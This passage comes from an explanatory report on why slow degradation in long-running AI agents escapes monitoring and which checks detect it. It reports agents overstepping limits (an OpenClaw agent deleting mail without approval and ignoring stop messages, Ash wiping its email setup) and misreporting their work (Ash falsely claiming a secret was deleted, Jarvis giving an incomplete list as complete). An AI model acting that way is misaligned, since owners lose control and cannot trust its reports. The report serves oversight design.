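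Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs. With the harness's default method, in which the model writes a summary without seeing its earlier reasoning, it did so in 13 of 35. Woolford and Suzuki also designed their own method, which keeps all of the agent's visible messages word for word, drops the reasoning and tool results, and lets the agent search the full record. With this method, the agent carried out its plan in 24 of 35 runs. When they blocked the search from returning old reasoning, it still did so in 40 of 70, so its visible messages and actions must often have been enough to reconstruct the decision.

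The difference was larger with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with the blocked-search version and in none of 20 with the default summary. Each of those default summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no solution. Replacing an open plan with this false conclusion is worse than leaving the plan out, because it gives the agent a reason not to look again.

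The experiment shows that compaction can reverse a settled decision, but it covers only one session, and its rates apply only to that case. Its designers had an interest in their own method, although they registered their main predictions in advance and used scorers who did not know which method had produced each result.

Other research suggests that compaction is especially likely to drop instructions about how to work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduces ConPact, a test of whether compaction preserves side constraints, which are instructions that should apply for the rest of a conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the compaction methods in that test kept an average of 17% of these constraints, while a separate step that copied them out and kept them in context preserved most. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*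 (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. One likely reason is that files and code contain traces of what the agent is building, whereas an instruction such as "ask me first" may exist only in the conversation.

Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user, described losing such an instruction in February 2026. Yue had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action without approval. This worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in a post that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began clearing out old mail and ignored several messages telling it to stop. This is one user's explanation, and the lost instruction does not explain why the agent ignored the later messages.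 But the case shows why a test on a small inbox can't reveal a fault that appears only when the context fills up.

Agents sometimes notice that they have lost information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs in Claude's context, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said that the other 60% were no longer available. The summary had room for only about 55 facts at their original length, so some of the correct answers may have come from patterns in the data or from the model's general knowledge. The result is more reassuring than AgingBench's, but it rests on only 20 questions, and AgingBench deliberately plants plausible wrong answers.

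### Errors that agents store and repeat

Many agents also save records of finished tasks and consult them for similar tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent is likely to copy the mistake and store the copy, which makes it more likely to retrieve the mistake again.

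They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, with four rules for what to store. The figures are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

| What the agent stores | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its 100 to 180 starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model judges good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
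| Tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every task led to worse performance than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. The team also ran versions of the driving agent in which they replaced each retrieved output with the correct one. When the agent stored every task, the gap between the ordinary and corrected versions kept widening, as it would if errors were spreading from record to record. The best rule in the table requires knowing the correct answer, which a working agent usually doesn't. The more realistic rule uses a language model as judge, and the driving agent still did worse with it than when it stored nothing new.

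Deleting a bad entry may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that it must restart a server before every test. If it follows this rule for a month, its records will show a restart before each successful test. If the owner then deletes the rule and the agent looks through those records for lessons, it may well arrive at the same rule again. Wang and colleagues found statistical associations between old and new rules that fit this account, but these don't prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

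The proposed remedy is to keep the records of what happened and throw away the lessons. For each new task, the agent works out advice from the records if it needs any, uses it once and discards it. Across three benchmarks and three models, this beat a memory of stored lessons in all nine combinations, for example by 53% to 34% on simulated science tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The cycle can still continue through the records, since they contain actions the agent took on bad advice.

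An agent can also draw faulty lessons from correct records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model went through the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions provided, and updated a file of lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles when it used the file. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

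To find out which part of the rewriting did the harm, the team restricted what the model could do at each update in a longer run:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
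| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy improved when the model could no longer edit old lessons, and improved again when it could not see them while writing new ones. This suggests that mistakes in early lessons influenced later lessons. Stronger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. When a coding agent had full control of its memory for 400 steps, its accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still better than without memory. An owner who compared results before and after the first few weeks could easily conclude that the memory was working and stop checking just as accuracy began to fall.

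Average accuracy can hide this harm, because memory may help with some tasks while spoiling others. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) counts the two effects separately. In its tests, memory turned 6.5% of successes into failures. Linking each lesson to the record it came from, so that the agent could check it, reduced this to 4.5%. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many harmful lessons contained a valid rule stated too broadly, and that narrowing the rule often fixed them.

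Most of these results favor keeping original records, which take little disk space. The 50 sessions in AgingBench are about half a megabyte of text, so a 20 GB disk could hold about two million sessions of that size, although records full of tool output would take more room. The bigger problem is that an agent may use an old record instead of a newer one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that after earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory, while withdrawing the contradicted entries maintained accuracy.

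Selective deletion can help if unhelpful records are identified accurately. Xiong and colleagues used correct answers to identify unhelpful records, and deleted those along with records the agent rarely retrieved. This left the health-records agent with 248 records instead of 1,012 and raised its accuracy from 39% to 43%. When a language model rated the records' helpfulness, deleting those with low ratings cut the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53%.

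## Why monitoring misses the decline

An agent that has lost half its stored facts still replies to messages, and the machine it runs on still shows normal memory use. Monitoring can miss such a decline for several reasons, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. Most of the evidence comes from databases, storage systems and other ordinary services.

### Gray failure

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It distinguishes a system's users, which may be people or other programs, from its observer, the component that checks the system's health so that repairs can start. A gray failure occurs when at least one user finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, a mismatch the paper calls differential observability.

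| | Users notice nothing | A user notices a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observer finds the system healthy | Normal operation, or a latent fault | Gray failure |
| Observer finds a fault | Early warning, or a false alarm | Failure that both can see |

A memory leak typically passes through three of these cells. At first the system absorbs it, then users get slow replies, and finally the program crashes and the observer detects the problem too. Automatic repair begins only at the last stage.

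In some Azure incidents, virtual machines had severe network problems that their manager did not detect. Each machine sent its heartbeat signals to a helper program on the same physical host, and the helper forwarded them over its own working connection, so the check never used the virtual machine's network. In one case, the manager recorded the machine as down only when the user rebooted it.

A fault can also look minor to the observer and serious to users. Suppose a data center has n core switches, one of which occasionally drops data, and each message takes a switch at random. If a request needs replies from m servers, the chance that it crosses the faulty switch at least once is

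P = 1 − ((n − 1) / n)^m

If a request contacts 100 servers and its traffic is spread randomly across 16 switches, one of them faulty, the request has about a 99.8% chance of crossing the faulty switch. That switch carries only a sixteenth of the traffic and delivers most of what it receives, but almost every request depends on it and may have to wait. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is faulty, so extra redundancy can make the service less reliable.

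Shapira and colleagues found a similar problem in Quinn, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Its replies repeatedly broke off with an unknown error when the subject was Hong Kong politics or research on censorship in language models. The team blamed the model's provider. Quinn would probably have passed a health check that used an unrelated question, such as one about the weather.

Huang and colleagues wrote that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents, but they were judging from experience and published no count. In their conference talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still described subtle faults as the usual cause of major cloud breakdowns.

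### Processes that stop in part

In a partial failure, some functions of a running program stop while the rest continue. Lou, Huang and Smith examined 100 partial failures in five widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the database Cassandra, in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (2020). They randomly sampled bug reports that developers had marked critical and discarded complete crashes, so the study shows what partial failures look like but not how common they are compared with crashes.

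In 48 of the 100 cases, some function made no progress even though the program could still answer its heartbeat on time. In 17, an operation became very slow. In 13, a module became a "zombie" in the study's terms, for example by leaving its normal loop after an unexpected error. Another 15 failures were silent and led to problems such as lost data or wrong results.

A health check can pass in such cases because the code that answers it needs little of what the real work needs. In slides about the study, Lou and colleagues describe an outage of ZooKeeper, a program that helps servers coordinate. An engineer sent its standard health query, "ruok", and got the standard reply, "imok". Reads worked too, but writes had been timing out for more than ten minutes. One thread had locked a piece of data to copy it, and the copying had stalled before the thread released the lock. Neither the health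 query nor the reads depended on that step. Restarting the affected process fixed the problem only briefly.

Specific inputs, conditions in the environment or faults in other programs triggered 71% of the failures, which makes them hard to reproduce before release. Developers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose them. Confusing symptoms sometimes misled developers even when the cause was simple. Overlapping changes also delayed the diagnosis of Claude Code's reasoning bug. When Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real failures, the best handwritten detector they tried caught only 11.

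At least once, an upgrade has left OpenClaw's gateway running with none of its 11 scheduled jobs loaded. A check that tested only whether the gateway was up would have passed.

### Promises broken without an error

A system can also complete an operation without returning an error and still violate a guarantee about what the operation does. A monitor that checks only for crashes, timeouts or error codes will miss this. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) call it a silent semantic violation in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*. They sampled bug reports from nine systems and found that silent violations made up an average of 39% of the likely production failures, ranging from 20% in the database MongoDB to 57% in the search engine ElasticSearch.

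In one case, Kafka, which passes messages between programs, lost some messages after confirming to the sender that it had stored them. The sender received no error, so it had no reason to try again. In another, MongoDB did not enforce the maximum cache size that its operator had set, and the operator relied on that limit for a while before performance suffered. In a third, ZooKeeper kept an entry that it was supposed to delete when the program that created it disconnected. That program had crashed, but because the entry remained, other programs went on trying to reach it.

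Testing did not prevent these failures, although in 73% of the cases at least one existing test covered the violated guarantee. Developers tend to write a test for one particular bug under one set of conditions, but the same guarantee can fail for a different reason. In more than two-thirds of the cases, the guarantee dated from the system's first stable release. A single check after an operation is often not enough, because in 40% of the cases the guarantee held at first and failed later. For example, a file system stored copies of its data on separate racks as guaranteed, but after some servers failed, all copies of one block ended up on the same rack.

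In the 34 cases where bug reports explain how users found the problem, the evidence was always indirect, such as an error in another request or something odd in a log. Some Cassandra users noticed deletion markers in a table from which they had never deleted anything. They stopped their migration and said they had been "quite lucky". The study could include only violations that somebody noticed, so actual detection is probably worse.

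Purpose-built checks do better but still miss some failures. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (2025) describes a tool that turns a system's existing tests into checks that run during normal operation. The checks caught 15 of the 20 silent failures that the tool's developers reproduced.

### Monitors that have stopped working

In 2017, attackers stole data on 148 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. The company's traffic monitor needed a valid certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date, to read the traffic. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), Equifax could not see the data leaving because the certificate had been out of date for 19 months.

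According to the committee's full report, quoted in the forum post *Chain of causality in Equifax breach (expired certificates disabling IPS capabilities)*, a device decrypted traffic to and from the affected system and passed it to tools that looked for intrusions. When the certificate expired, the device's default setting let traffic through without decrypting it. The tools could not analyze encrypted traffic, so they had no basis for raising an alarm.

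Official accounts disagree about how long the certificate had been expired. The committee dated the expiry to January 31, 2016, about 18 months before Equifax discovered the attack on July 29, 2017. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Data Protection* that the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, apparently based on what Equifax officials said. On either account, the monitor was not working at any point in the attack, which lasted about 76 days and included some 9,000 database queries. An administrator found the expired certificate during a routine check, replaced it, and recognized signs of an intrusion once inspection resumed.

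The attackers got in through a known flaw in web software that Equifax had failed to patch, and the expired certificate kept them hidden. The device's default setting kept the website available but concealed the loss of monitoring. If the device had blocked all traffic instead, customers would have lost access to the website and somebody would probably have renewed the certificate quickly.

Some people at Equifax knew that the inspection devices lacked certificates. Packt Hub, relaying the committee's findings, quotes a January 20, 2017 entry about the problem in the company's own list of vulnerabilities. The company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring domains critical to its business, so it is harder to blame the failure on one missed renewal. In Reason's terms, each expired certificate was a token, and the lack of a working renewal process was the type.

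A monitor can also fail along with the system it monitors, as when the Kinesis outage disrupted alarms in the Amazon monitoring service that relied on Kinesis. Or it can keep running but report a wrong number. Lou and colleagues mention a global Google outage that followed a quota system's false reading of zero.

Huang and colleagues describe how a reporting bug led to a chain of server failures in Azure's storage. One server was badly short of capacity, but because of the bug, the software that assigned data to servers didn't detect the shortage. It kept sending the server new data until the server crashed and rebooted, then sent it more. After repeated reboots, a failure detector took the server out of service, which increased the load on the others until more of them failed in the same way. Customers' virtual machines had begun reporting more storage errors before the storage team's own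 monitoring detected a problem, so there had been time to act.

### Silence taken as good news

Many monitors send a message only when they find a problem. If no message arrives, all may be well, the monitor may have stopped, or its message may have been lost, as GitLab's rejected emails were. OpenClaw's heartbeat turns are ambiguous in the same way, because the harness discards the all-clear replies that would show the owner that the agent is running.

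An invented example shows how little an owner learns from silence alone. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent has stopped, and that a working agent has something to report on 5% of days. After 30 days without a message, the chance that it has stopped is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95³⁰) ≈ 4.5%

If a working agent sent a daily message that arrived 99% of the time, one missing message would raise the chance of agent failure from 1% to about 50%, and a second would raise it to 99%. But a daily message is weak evidence that the agent did its work, because a model can write that nothing needs attention without opening the mailbox it was supposed to check.

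### False reports of success

Shapira and colleagues saw several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task but the state of the system contradicted the report. In one test, a researcher asked Ash, the agent that later announced "Setup Complete" for two endless scripts, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. This cut off Ash's own access to email, but Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website.

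The next day the owner asked for a summary of the previous day. Ash published an account of the episode on a social network for agents that included the words "Nuclear options work". An owner who relied on such summaries to monitor the agent would have counted the failed deletion as a success.

Ash made a similar mistake when a researcher objected to being named in a public post. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but the whole conversation was still in its current session's context. In both cases Ash deleted one copy of the information and described this as deleting all of it.

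Another agent, Jarvis, gave an incomplete answer that looked complete. A researcher asked for all the emails received in a 12-hour period, and Jarvis listed six. It listed all 18 after the researcher asked it to cross-check.

These errors plausibly share a cause. A model writes its report from its context, which is mainly the request, the commands it ran and their output. If a command to delete local files finishes without an error, the context contains evidence that the deletion worked but may not mention a second copy on another company's server. Any monitor that reads only the agent's messages will make the same mistake.

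### Whether agents are harder to monitor

An agent's response times vary far more than those of a typical database. One turn may take seconds and another hours, so a time limit can't easily distinguish a stuck agent from a busy one. A database slowdown may be obvious, as when average read time rose from 6 milliseconds to more than 100 after one Cassandra upgrade. Gradient Labs' engineers had a harder problem when their agent slowed down, and at first they blamed an outage at a model provider. Long jobs on ordinary servers can be just as hard to judge, as GitLab's engineers found when their database rebuild hung without useful output. Individual steps within an agent, such as writing a file or searching the memory store, may have steadier timings, so monitoring their speed may still be useful.

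Agents and ordinary services can both return well-formed replies that are wrong, but an agent's replies are harder for a program to check. An agent that has forgotten a fact may write a polished email with the wrong name in it, and Kafka has confirmed messages that it then lost. Kafka's confirmation has a precise meaning, so a program can later look for the message. An agent's statement that a mailbox is "all caught up" could mean that the agent answered every message or only that it read them.

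People also often say that agents have no fixed normal behavior to compare against, but this is partly true of large services as well. One version of Kafka had 379 configuration settings, and Lou and colleagues found that developers often described promises vaguely, such as that a function "should produce correct results". Even so, 87% of the violations they studied broke a promise stated somewhere in the system's documentation or settings, so an engineer who suspected a problem usually had a standard to check against. The closest equivalent for an OpenClaw agent is its instruction files, but the instruction there may be only to answer email "when appropriate", and the agent can edit the files.

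## Monitoring designs that detect slow degradation

An agent's owner needs several kinds of check, because one that detects a filling disk won't detect a forgotten instruction, or vice versa. Checks that measure the machine, such as disk monitors, have been used on servers for decades. Checks that examine what an agent remembers or does, such as quizzing it about an instruction, are newer, and their developers have mostly tested them in benchmarks or on a few chosen cases.

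### Levels, growth and forecasts

The simplest check measures saturation, the share of a limit in use, and raises an alarm when that share passes a fixed threshold such as 90%. It needs no history, but how much warning it gives depends on how fast use is growing. On a 20 GB disk, 90% leaves 2 GB, which lasts 13 days at 0.15 GB a day. The leaking OpenClaw gateway described earlier, which gained about 3.6 GB a day on a computer with 24 GB of memory, would have gone from 90% to full in 16 hours.

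A saturation check also works only for limits that somebody chose to measure. Neither Amazon nor NASA was monitoring the resource that ran out in the Kinesis and Spirit failures. On Linux, creating a file can fail even when the disk has free space, because many file systems have a fixed limit on the number of files. An agent that leaves a small transcript for every run might reach that limit before it fills the disk.

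Memory is harder to monitor than disk space because an agent's use of it fluctuates widely. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured resource use inside the isolated environments where coding agents run their tools, and found that a compiler may need gigabytes while reading a file needs very little. An alert set low enough to catch a slow leak could therefore go off whenever the agent compiles something. Comparing the lowest reading from each day avoids many of these false alarms, since memory that a program never releases raises the minimum as well as the peaks.

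An alarm can instead depend on the time left before a limit. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, has a function for this called predict_linear, which fits a straight line to recent readings by least squares and extends it to a chosen moment. A typical rule for free disk space is

`predict_linear(node_filesystem_avail_bytes[6h], 4 * 24 * 3600) < 0`

This raises an alarm if the trend of the past six hours would use up the free space within four days.

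The forecast depends heavily on the window of data used. Suppose an agent writes 1 GB of temporary files during an eight-hour working day and a nightly job deletes them. With 10 GB free, a six-hour window in the afternoon shows growth of 0.125 GB an hour and gives a forecast of a full disk in 80 hours, so the alarm goes off every working day although the disk never fills. A window of several days would avoid these false alarms but make the monitor slower to respond to a real change, and sudden jumps can't be forecast with a window of any length.

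### Testing whether a trend is real

When readings are few and noisy, an owner may want to know whether use is rising at all. The Mann-Kendall test compares every reading with every later one:

S = Σ sgn(y_l − y_k), over all pairs with k < l

Here y_k and y_l are the readings at times k and l, and sgn is 1 for a rise, 0 for no change and −1 for a fall. S is therefore the number of rises minus the number of falls. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's guide *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, the trend need not be linear and, unlike linear regression, the test does not require normally distributed errors.

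Suppose an agent's disk holds 5.0, 5.2, 5.1, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.7 GB on six successive days. These readings form 15 pairs. Disk use rose in 14 of them and fell in one, from 5.2 to 5.1, so S = 14 − 1 = 13. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders of these readings give an S of 13 or more, so the probability of this happening in random order is about 0.8%.

The test gives no growth rate, so people often pair it with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs:

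b = median of (y_l − y_k) / (l − k), over all pairs with k < l

For these readings, b is about 0.133 GB a day. The disk has 20 − 5.7 = 14.3 GB free, so at that rate it will be full in about 107 days.

Least squares gives nearly the same slope, 0.134 GB a day, but a single outlier affects it more. If the agent had also downloaded a 3 GB file on the last day, the least-squares slope would have risen to 0.56 and Sen's slope only to 0.20. S would have stayed at 13, because it doesn't depend on the size of each rise.

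For the same reason, the test can flag growth that doesn't matter. With 30 readings there are 435 pairs, and 273 rises and 162 falls are significant at the usual 5% level, however small the rises are. Growth of 1 MB a day could trigger an alarm, even though it would take about 39 years to fill the disk in the example. An alarm should also require a minimum slope or a maximum time left until the resource runs out.

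The test has a worse problem with software data, where it often signals a leak that isn't there. Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging*, wrote a program that repeatedly requested and released memory, and made 0%, 0.5% or 1% of the releases fail. They took readings about every nine seconds for 5,000 seconds, under light, normal and heavy load. Applied to the latest 40 readings, about six minutes of data, the test found a trend in the machine's free memory almost all the time, whether or not the program was leaking. Applying it to the program's own memory use produced fewer false alarms but missed many of the real leaks.

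The test worked better when it used every reading since the start. Applied to heap usage (memory the program had requested but not yet released), it reliably distinguished leaking from healthy runs after 2,000 seconds under light and normal load. Under heavy load, it raised many false alarms after about 3,000 seconds. Machida and colleagues concluded that the test generally either is unreliable on its own or needs long measurement.

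Slow degradation is hard to detect partly because successive readings are not independent. A program's memory use is usually close to what it was nine seconds earlier, so ordinary fluctuations can look like a trend. A real trend may also have a harmless cause. *A Systematic Differential Analysis for Fast and Robust Detection of Software Aging* reports that free memory fell in its experiments even when nothing leaked, and that short tests increase false alarms. It proposes comparing a new version of a program with an earlier one, so that normal growth appears in both.

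These objections matter less for disk space, because a filling disk needs attention whether or not a bug is the cause. Memory use often rises for a while and then levels off, as it did at Gradient Labs.

### Comparing many machines

Leaks are easier to separate from normal variation when many machines run the same program. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that looks for memory leaks in the software that runs Azure on millions of servers. Before RESIN, each team looked for its own leaks, and some used fixed thresholds that raised many false alarms.

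On each server, a monitoring program records memory use every five minutes, separately for each program and for parts of the operating system's kernel. RESIN reduces these readings to hourly averages. For each kind of program, it then counts the servers on which that program uses at least 50 MB, at least 100 MB and so on, through 20 sizes up to 50 GB. It compares the last five days of each count with the ten days before, and flags a count c if

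c > μ + 3σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier counts. One busy server hardly changes the counts, but a faulty release makes the program grow on many servers at once.

RESIN then checks the flagged program on individual servers for the start of a sustained rise in memory use. It begins this search again after a sudden jump, or when memory use falls below the level at which the rise began. It takes memory snapshots on the servers most likely to have a leak to find which code requested the accumulating memory. It can also restart leaking programs automatically.

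From July 2020 to August 2021, RESIN opened 564 tickets. Developers resolved 291 of them and marked seven as false alarms. A search of Azure's issue tracker found only four leaks that RESIN had missed or that people had found first. Between September 2020 and September 2021, unexpected virtual machine reboots caused by low memory fell by a factor of 41. On historical data, RESIN produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than fixed rules, such as an alarm when a program passed 500 MB on more than 40 servers.

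This is unusually good evidence for a monitoring design, but it has gaps. Some of the 273 unresolved tickets may also have been false alarms, and the tracker search could find only leaks that someone had noticed. The decline in reboots reflects automatic restarts as well as detection. The decline also began before the measured period, and there was no comparison group.

Two of the leaks show why it helps to measure more than the suspect program. In one, a developer fixed an unrelated problem by making a program wait for changes to a configuration file in five-second steps instead of indefinitely. Each step left an object in the kernel's memory, so the kernel's memory use grew while the program's stayed low. In the other, a program kept crashing before it could delete its firewall rules and added them again at every restart, so the firewall process used more memory. Six of the 14 tickets that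 Lou and colleagues followed closely involved such interactions between components.

The RESIN paper also examines how memory grew in 51 leaks. Growth was steady in 63% of them, which suits a straight-line forecast. Most of the rest grew in steps or occasional spikes, which such a forecast handles badly. RESIN once accidentally left its memory tracing running, which set off its own alarms, so a scheduled task now cleans up leftover tracing.

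The owner of a single agent can't use this method, but a harness developer or hosting company could, for example by counting how many gateways use more than 1 GB after each release. Agents differ in their tools and workloads, so their variations may cancel out less well than those of identical Azure programs.

Microsoft's *Advancing memory leak detection with AIOps* (2024) later publicly described RESIN as a system in production use. Other research has tried to catch leaks before release. *LeakGuard* (2025) analyzes source code without running it, and found 129 unknown leaks, all of which developers confirmed, in projects that commercial tools had already tested extensively. This kind of analysis has difficulty detecting data that a program can still reach but never uses again, such as OpenClaw's growing list of finished sessions.

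### Checking that work gets done

All of these checks stop without raising an alarm if the program that takes the readings crashes. An absence alert can detect this. The program sends a message to a separate service after each successful run, and the service raises an alarm if no message arrives by a deadline. The deadline is usually the scheduled time plus the program's normal running time and a grace period.

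A stricter deadline causes more false alarms. An hourly job sends about 720 messages a month, so if 1% of them are lost, raising an alarm for every missing message would cause about seven false alarms a month. Waiting for two missing messages in a row reduces this to about one every 14 months, if the losses are independent, but delays a real alarm by an hour.

The job should send its message only after checking the result. For a backup, it might check that the file exists and has a plausible size. A message sent at the start shows only that the scheduler works. In an agent, ordinary code, not the model, should send the message. The receiving service shouldn't share the agent's disk, network or mail login. An absence alert can't detect a job that runs forever or one that nobody registered.

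A liveness check tests only whether a program responds, so it can pass during a partial failure. A progress signal measures whether the program's work is advancing. For an agent that answers email, the number of replies a day is a poor progress signal because a quiet day looks like a failure. The age of the oldest unanswered message is better because it stays near zero when there is nothing to do and rises when the agent stops replying. However, it doesn't detect incorrect replies, because a message counts as answered even if the agent quotes the wrong price.

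The best evidence for checks of this kind comes from server software. OmegaGen, a tool described in Lou's dissertation, generates checks that imitate risky parts of a program's work, such as writing to disk. These checks caught 20 of the 22 reproduced partial failures mentioned earlier, with a median delay of about four seconds, while the best handwritten detector caught 11. The same approach could work for a harness, which is an ordinary program, but a model's decisions have no source code from which to generate checks.

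### Probing memory and tools

A probe is a test with a known correct result, run on a live system to check that it still works. To probe an agent's memory, an owner can plant facts, such as the phone number of an invented supplier, and ask for them later. Because the owner knows the correct answers, they can also use AgingBench's method to trace an error to the stage that caused it. A useful set of probes tests a fact that has since changed, a fact that is easy to confuse with another, and an instruction about how to work, because compaction often drops such instructions.

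The number of planted facts determines how small a loss the owner can detect. If a share f of all facts has disappeared at random, the chance that at least one of k planted facts is missing is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With a loss of 10%, five planted facts reveal it 41% of the time, and 20 reveal it 88% of the time.

The probe can also interfere with what it measures. If the harness logs the question and the answer, the planted fact reappears in a recent log and becomes easier to find than ordinary facts of the same age. Running the probe on a copy of the memory store avoids this. The questions should resemble real work, as AgingBench's email tasks do.

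A probe can test a tool by sending an email to a test mailbox, where a separate program confirms that it arrived, or by writing a file and reading it back. This catches an expired login before a real task needs the tool. When a key or certificate has a known expiry date, it is simpler to read the date and warn the owner weeks ahead.

A probe misses faults that its input doesn't trigger, such as Quinn's failures on certain political subjects. The evidence for planted facts comes from benchmarks, so it can't show how often this method would catch degradation in working agents.

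### Comparing claims with the system's state

When an agent reports that it has finished a task, another program can check whether it did. Checking the provider's mailbox would have exposed Ash's false report that an email had been deleted, and a count on the server would have shown that Jarvis's list was incomplete.

The checking program needs its own access to the system, because it can repeat the errors of the agent's tools if it relies on them. It also needs a precise claim to check, so a harness could require the agent to report finished work in fixed fields, such as the action, the item and its location.

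The same kind of comparison can find work without an owner. The owner keeps a register of the scheduled jobs and long-running processes that should exist, and a program compares it every day with what the machine is running. This would have reported Ash's two endless scripts, which would not have been in the register, and the 11 jobs that went missing after the OpenClaw upgrade. The weakness of this design is that whenever somebody forgets to update the register, the comparison raises a false alarm or overlooks a job that should have ended.

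### What OpenTelemetry records

An agent's work is easier to check with a record of what it did. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data so that tools from different companies can read it. One of its basic units is the span, a record of one timed operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating and invoking an agent, with fields for its name, model, conversation, errors and token use. Other spans cover calls to the model and to tools.

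According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the records by default include only details such as model names, token counts and durations, and leave out prompts and tool arguments, which may be sensitive. These details still reveal some slow changes, such as the rise in input tokens per turn as an agent's context and memory files grow. The records also count the tokens that the provider read from its cache, and a sudden fall in the share of cached tokens could have pointed to Claude Code's reasoning bug. If an agent reports an empty mailbox but the record contains no call to its mail tool, the agent probably didn't check the mailbox.

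Newer versions of the conventions also cover memory operations. Latitude's *Memory* describes a commercial product that uses them to store every version of each memory record, with a link to the session that changed it. A mass deletion like the one in AgingBench would stand out in such a history, but this requires the harness to report each operation. An OpenClaw agent can also edit its memory files from the command line, and that edit might appear only as a shell command.

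OpenTelemetry's conventions for creating and invoking agents do not include fields for free disk space, running processes or scheduled jobs. It has separate conventions for machine metrics, so an operator can collect both kinds of data, but still has to work out which agent turn started a particular background process. A job that never starts produces no span, so detecting it requires an absence alert, which fires when expected data does not arrive.

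The conventions are also still changing. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Greptime (2026) lists changes in each of five earlier releases, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. After an upgrade, an alarm rule that still used the old name could stop matching anything without producing an error.

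### What operating-system tracing adds

When an agent runs a shell script, its harness may record only a single tool call, not the files and programs the script uses. To fill this gap, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts it. It also records when the agent or any of its descendant processes starts a process, opens a file or makes a connection.

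AgentSight links these actions to the model's replies by tracking which process started which, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and matching file names, addresses or commands in the reply to those in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

In three programming tasks with Claude Code, AgentSight slowed the work by 0.4% to 4.9%. In one demonstration, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and a second model identified the loop. In another demonstration, the record showed that some of six coding agents were waiting for files that others had locked. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

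Delayed work is harder to trace. A job that an agent schedules for next month runs long after the half-second window, and the system's scheduler may start it outside the agent's family of processes. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentSight fails in such cases. The AgentLoupe tool labels each exchange with the model, and the kernel passes the label on to the processes and files that result. If an agent writes a script and an unrelated program runs it later, the label on the file still leads back to the original exchange. AgentLoupe slowed the work by less than 8% on average. Its evidence also consists of case studies, mainly of attacks. It keeps its labels in kernel memory, so a reboot may erase them.

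Two other recent tools deal with parts of the same problem. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks which agent process touched which file. *AgentPProf* (2026) adds up resource use across long runs, so an owner could learn, for example, that code review takes 40% of the token budget.

Tracing is more useful for finding the cause of resource growth than for detecting it. A disk gauge can detect that the disk is filling with less overhead, and a trace can then identify the script responsible. An agent with administrator rights could also stop the tracer, so the gauge should not depend on the tracer.

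### How many alarms are false

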